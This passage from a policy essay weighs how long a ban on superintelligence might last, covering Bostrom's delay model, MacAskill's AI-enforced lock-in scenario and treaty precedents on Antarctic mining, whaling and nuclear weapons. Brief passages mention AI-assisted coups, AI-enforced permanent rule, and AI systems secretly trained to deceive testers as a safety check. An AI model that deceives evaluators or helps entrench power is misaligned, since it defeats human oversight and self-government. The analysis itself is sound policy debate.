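or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a starting risk of 10% justifies no delay, 20% justifies about eight months, and 50% justifies about nine years. In the last two cases, the model builds superintelligence once the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19%. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lowers that to about 15%.

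In more elaborate versions, the best policy is usually a pause of months or a few years, starting when developers are able to build the system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from haste, so giving priority to the worst off would mean moving faster still. When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he thinks the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. He does not endorse a particular policy.

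A ban that lasted 50 years would therefore deny most people now alive any chance of these benefits. Few campaigners tell voters that such a ban would require today's patients to give up a possible cure so that their descendants could have more choices.

Bostrom's model deliberately counts only people who already exist, and he leaves other perspectives for later work. The model gives future people's options no value, so it doesn't test whether waiting leaves them more. In 2003, Bostrom showed that very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely and future generations counted. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes humanity's perspective and still finds that a risk of a few percent, far below 97%, could be a rational gamble. Binder also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying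 if a few company leaders make the decision.

It may also be possible to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that arrives within five years and slows age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. A ban could allow specialized medical AI, which might help produce such a treatment, though this isn't guaranteed.

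Other critics reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He and Bostrom partly disagree about the odds, which Bostrom's model takes as given, but many people would also refuse to let anyone gamble with everybody's life, however good the average result. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He adjusts for this, but the adjustment only lengthens the delays somewhat.

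### Permanent stagnation

Some opponents of a long ban think it would itself be a catastrophe. They believe that if humanity never built superintelligence, it would lose most of its potential, even if nobody died as a result. It would also have to face engineered pandemics and other dangers without the help of more capable AI. On this view, both choices are irreversible, and the asymmetry argument fails.

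Bostrom suggests that a short pause could last indefinitely without anyone planning it. A government could postpone superintelligence each time the date came around, as a swimmer might keep putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have a personal reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or an international body controlled the decision. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials design it as a practical measure. The campaigns most able to pass a ban may therefore have the highest *q*.

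Supporters of a ban can answer that stopping one technology rarely stops the others. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power supplied only about a fifth that year, but the economy had still grown. The comparison is imperfect because superintelligence might speed up every science at once, so banning it could prevent much more progress. But people would still have all the ordinary ways of making progress, including existing AI.

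A better answer is that stagnation closes off the future only if it is permanent. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a century's delay would use up very little of humanity's time. Even Denmark's King's Law, which was meant to last forever, lasted only 183 years. A legal ban is therefore much more likely to postpone superintelligence than to prevent it forever. The delay would still be bad for people who died during it, but that objection repeats Bostrom's argument and is not about humanity's potential.

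### Enforcement and tyranny

Critics also fear that a government able to enforce a ban for decades could suppress much else. Bostrom lists a drift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that a ban with a national security exemption could move AI into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. If the surveillance used to enforce the ban outlasted it, later generations would have fewer freedoms even after repeal. The danger grows with time because the policing needed to enforce a ban gets more intrusive as AI gets cheaper to build.

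This is a strong reason to avoid a ban that depends on ever-expanding surveillance, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence, which would give an aspiring dictator far more useful tools. A government without advanced AI depends on soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and on successors who may change course. A ban would not remove the risk of tyranny, because existing AI already makes surveillance cheaper, but it could preserve some of the limits that have ended past dictatorships.

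### How superintelligence could bind future generations

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could let people fix the future in a way no law has managed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he imagines a dominant government that wants its constitution to last forever. It could:

- train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at most tasks, to understand the constitution and want to enforce it
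- put that AI in charge of the country, or design all military and police robots to obey the constitution
- store copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all
- reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions had not drifted from their goals

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Such a system would close most of the ways people have escaped entrenched laws. Judges could not reinterpret the text, officials could not quietly stop enforcing it, and a revolution would have to defeat an army that never changed sides. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or create AI citizens who already agreed with them.

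A government would not need the power to make its rule permanent at the outset. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to find a way to stay for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in, like extinction, could therefore be irreversible. Even a superintelligence that stayed perfectly under control could bind later generations more tightly than any ban, if a few people controlled it.

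This strengthens the asymmetry argument, but it doesn't make a ban the obvious answer. If democracies banned advanced AI and dictatorships built it, the dictatorships might permanently determine the future. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests slowing AI progress just when it becomes fastest, but also lists speeding up AI development in democracies to stop autocracies from dominating. He thinks American and Chinese leaders might agree to slow down, because neither would want an economy that doubled every six months. But each would be tempted to cheat if a short burst of faster development could put their country decisively ahead.

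In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem with an earlier version of these ideas. He objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to hold back change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself be hard to remove, and so could an international agency able to stop superintelligence everywhere.

Governments could also use AI to enforce a ban. MacAskill expects that countries could eventually design their military and police AI to uphold a treaty indefinitely, and two governments afraid of superintelligence might choose to do this with a ban. The AI would have to be capable enough to police the whole world but not so dangerous that the treaty would forbid it. If such a system existed, it might keep a ban in force for longer than any constitution has lasted, even after people had learned to build superintelligence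 safely and wanted to do so.

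## Bans that must be renewed or can be lifted on conditions

Drafters can include a date for reconsidering a ban, or a condition for lifting it, to try to keep it from outlasting its purpose. International agreements on Antarctic mining, whaling and nuclear weapons all contain terms like these and are still in force after decades. Their survival is encouraging for supporters of an AI ban, but it gives less reason to hope that the ban would end once it was no longer needed.

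### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed some mining. The next year Australia refused to sign it and, with France, proposed a ban instead. This led to the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

The United States held up the signing in June 1991 because it wanted more time to study the Antarctic mining ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. The other 25 voting members were ready to sign. Negotiators then offered different terms for lifting the ban, and President George H. W. Bush agreed to sign. In a 1991 statement on his presidential library's website, he said the new terms protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations".

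Until 2048, lifting the ban takes the agreement of every country with a vote on Antarctic affairs. After that, any of them can call a review conference. Article 25 of the protocol, which the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces, sets three conditions for lifting the ban this way:

- A majority of the protocol's members must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991.
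- Three quarters of the countries with a vote must ratify it, including all 26.
- The change must include binding rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable.

Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto after 2048. But if a change adopted by a conference hasn't come into force within three years, any member may leave the protocol on two years' notice. A country that wanted to mine could leave this way in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if most of the others had already voted for mining.

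The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. Member countries have reaffirmed it several times, and in 2023 they adopted a resolution that it does not expire "in 2048 or any other year", as the US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024). The ban hasn't been seriously tested, though, because mining under thick ice would cost far more than mining elsewhere.

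### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, partly because scientists could not agree on how many whales it was safe to kill. The decision required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast, according to the convention's text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946).

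The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe limits. It would have protected any population below 54% of its natural size, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. The scientific committee backed the method unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that the Commission had treated the scientists' advice "with contempt".

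The Commission later accepted the method but required an inspection scheme before whaling could resume. Members then argued about observers, DNA records and costs until 2006, when a working group reported that the talks were at an impasse, according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*. Inspection was a reasonable demand, since the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports for decades. But many members also opposed killing whales however many there were, so no scientific finding would have changed their votes.

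In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the whaling moratorium. It received 23 votes in favor and 29 against, but needed 39, three-quarters of the votes cast. A year later, members voted 33 to 32 that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The moratorium stayed in force because lifting it required 49 of the 65 votes. In 2018 Japan tried and failed to replace the three-quarters rule with a simple majority, according to *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018), by the animal welfare group AWI.

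That December, Japan announced that it was leaving the Commission. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though it was required to do so by 1990. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

Norway lodged a formal objection in time and has not withdrawn it, so the moratorium on commercial whaling does not bind Norway, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Norway therefore never had to leave the International Whaling Commission. Iceland's government plans its own permanent whaling ban, which would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries hunting whales commercially, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026).

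The whaling moratorium is now 40 years old. On the last day of the Commission's latest meeting, a member withdrew a resolution that could have led to the moratorium's end, Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. This is a good result for whales, because a few whaling countries cannot undo the protection that the others provide, but an AI treaty with two exempt countries might achieve very little.

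The whaling moratorium also suggests that an AI ban may continue even after its safety condition is met. If researchers proved that superintelligence was controllable, supporters of the ban who worry mainly about jobs or religion could ask for other conditions, as opponents of whaling did.

### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. In 1995, its members had to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. They could not let it expire that year.

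Many countries without nuclear weapons feared that making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanent would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how these countries bargained over the treaty's extension. Indonesia and South Africa tied a permanent extension to stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals. Arab states obtained a resolution in favour of a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. The conference then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, on the grounds that "a majority exists" for doing so (NPT Review Conference, *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1995).

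The permanent extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has held up better than the accountability that was meant to come with it. Governments finished negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1996, as the deal required, but it has never come into force, and the planned Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction does not exist. The last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed outcome. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together at the latest conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The other members can complain, but because the treaty is now permanent, they can no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

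Repeated fixed terms would have preserved that threat but put the treaty at some risk. In 2026, Russia, China and Iran blocked even an agreement on how to strengthen the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). If the treaty had needed a unanimous renewal that year, it might well have ended.

An AI treaty would involve a similar bargain. In Miotti's draft, members promise to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. Countries with no AI industry would have little way to enforce that promise unless the treaty periodically needed their votes. Drafters could copy the NPT's original choice between a fixed extension and an indefinite one. A renewal conference would then give those countries leverage without including the option of ending the ban immediately.

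### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is riskier for a ban because the ban ends if the legislature does nothing. Congress initially set two gun bans to expire after ten years. In 1988 it banned guns that metal detectors cannot find, and it has renewed that ban four times, most recently in 2024. In 1994 it banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons", but it let that ban expire in 2004 although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. Hardly anyone wanted to own an undetectable gun, but the assault weapons ban had many well-organised opponents, who only had to prevent a vote to renew it.

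Temporary measures can also be renewed routinely or made permanent. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. A House subcommittee dropped this ban in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. In 1998, Congress adopted a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. Congress also set an end date for 16 surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

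These cases are well known but not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often legislatures renew temporary laws. But they suggest renewal is easy when a government agency or an industry wants the law, or when few people oppose it. An AI ban would probably be more like the assault weapons ban, with majority support in polls but rich, organised opponents. Its supporters could improve their chances by attaching the renewal to a spending bill, since opponents would then have to block the whole bill to end the ban.

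### Who would decide that AI is safe

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban in place until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The whaling scientists agreed unanimously, but AI researchers might never reach a consensus. They would be judging a machine that nobody had built, and some would work for companies that stood to profit from building it. A legislature could appoint a panel to judge whether a consensus existed, but whoever chose the panel would strongly influence its answer. A referendum could settle whether the public agreed to lift the ban, though the result would depend heavily on how the question described the alternatives.

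Miotti's draft treaty would let an international agency decide whether to lift the limit on training. The limit "may be lifted" if the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build superintelligence safely, so the agency could have that evidence and still keep the limit, much as the Whaling Commission did. It could also make the more dangerous mistake of lifting the limit without good enough evidence, because it would be judging its own ability to do something its researchers had spent years preparing to do. The treaty would come into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, so two governments could negotiate the agency's rules before any others joined.

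The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty that would be much harder to amend. Members would consider an amendment only if a third of them supported it, and a single vote against would then defeat it. If the treaty had 100 members and each independently had a 2% chance of voting against an amendment, the amendment would pass only about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Members would not decide independently, but any one of them could demand concessions in return for its consent.

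The draft treaty is less rigid than this suggests. An amendment recommended by its executive council takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so a government that wanted to keep the ban would have to object in time. More importantly, a majority of the council can change definitions and methods in seven articles, as long as the changes do not fundamentally revise the articles' purposes. The treaty needs a power like this to keep up as AI gets cheaper. But the article on amendments does not distinguish between tightening a definition and loosening it, so governments that could not get the ban repealed might still weaken it by majority vote.

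### Could the condition ever be met?

Governments can meet the Antarctic condition if they want to, because it requires them to write rules for mining. The AI conditions depend on whether people can control superintelligence, which governments cannot settle by negotiating. If control is impossible, a condition that nobody can meet does no harm, since the ban should never end. But if control is possible and no test result could convince the people in charge, the ban would be permanent in practice, even though its supporters had promised it would not be.

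Drafters could reduce this problem by describing in advance what evidence would be enough, as the whaling scientists did with their 54% rule. For example, they could require researchers to detect hidden aims in a series of weaker AI systems that a rival team had secretly trained to deceive them. Developers would design systems to pass whatever test the law described, and success with weak systems might not carry over to stronger ones. Still, people in 2060 would know what they had to show, and if they showed it, a refusal to lift the ban would be much more noticeable.

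### Albert's entrenchment simulator

Richard Albert's alternative to unamendable clauses, the entrenchment simulator, relies on time and repeated votes rather than proof of safety. Nobody could amend a new clause during an initial period, which Albert thinks should last about a generation. After that, the clause would still be harder to amend than the rest of the constitution. In his most demanding example, a change needs approval from three quarters of the national legislature, of the state legislatures and of the voters. Voters would also have to approve the change twice, with a gap such as five years between the votes.

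If a country adopted an AI ban of this kind in 2030 with a 20-year initial period, voters could approve its repeal in 2050 at the earliest and confirm the decision in 2055. The five-year gap would be useful if the first vote took place during a panic about a rival's progress, because there would probably be at least one election before the second vote. But a government that believed it was about to lose an AI race might break the rule rather than wait five years.

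The initial period fits AI less well. Albert wants it to give new values time to take root, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening the ban for 20 years, so drafters would have to leave the technical definitions to ordinary law. They should also be careful with one of Albert's sample rules, which requires a supermajority of all eligible citizens, not just of those who vote. At the 64% turnout of Austria's nuclear referendum, even a unanimous vote would fall short of two thirds.

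### A target for opponents

Conditions answer part of the dead hand objection, because they give later generations a lawful way to end the ban. They also give opponents a specific target. AI companies could fund research showing that the safety test had been passed, lobby for friendly appointments to the body that judged it, and time their campaigns for the renewal date. Critics accused Japan of using foreign aid to win small countries' votes on whaling, which Japan denied. Even a condition that fails to end a ban can help the ban's opponents. Japan used the missed 1990 deadline as a reason to leave the International Whaling Commission.

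The Madrid Protocol limits one of these tactics, recruiting new members to outvote the existing ones, by giving a veto to a fixed group of 26 countries from 1991. An AI treaty could give its founders a similar veto, but some of them might have little to do with AI by 2060. A non-founder that had become important to enforcement by then would have no veto, so it might be reluctant to join.

Supporters could leave out conditions, but companies that wanted to build superintelligence would then campaign against the whole ban instead of against a test for lifting it or a renewal date. They might also find more allies, because people who wanted the ban lifted once AI was safe could lawfully achieve that only through repeal.
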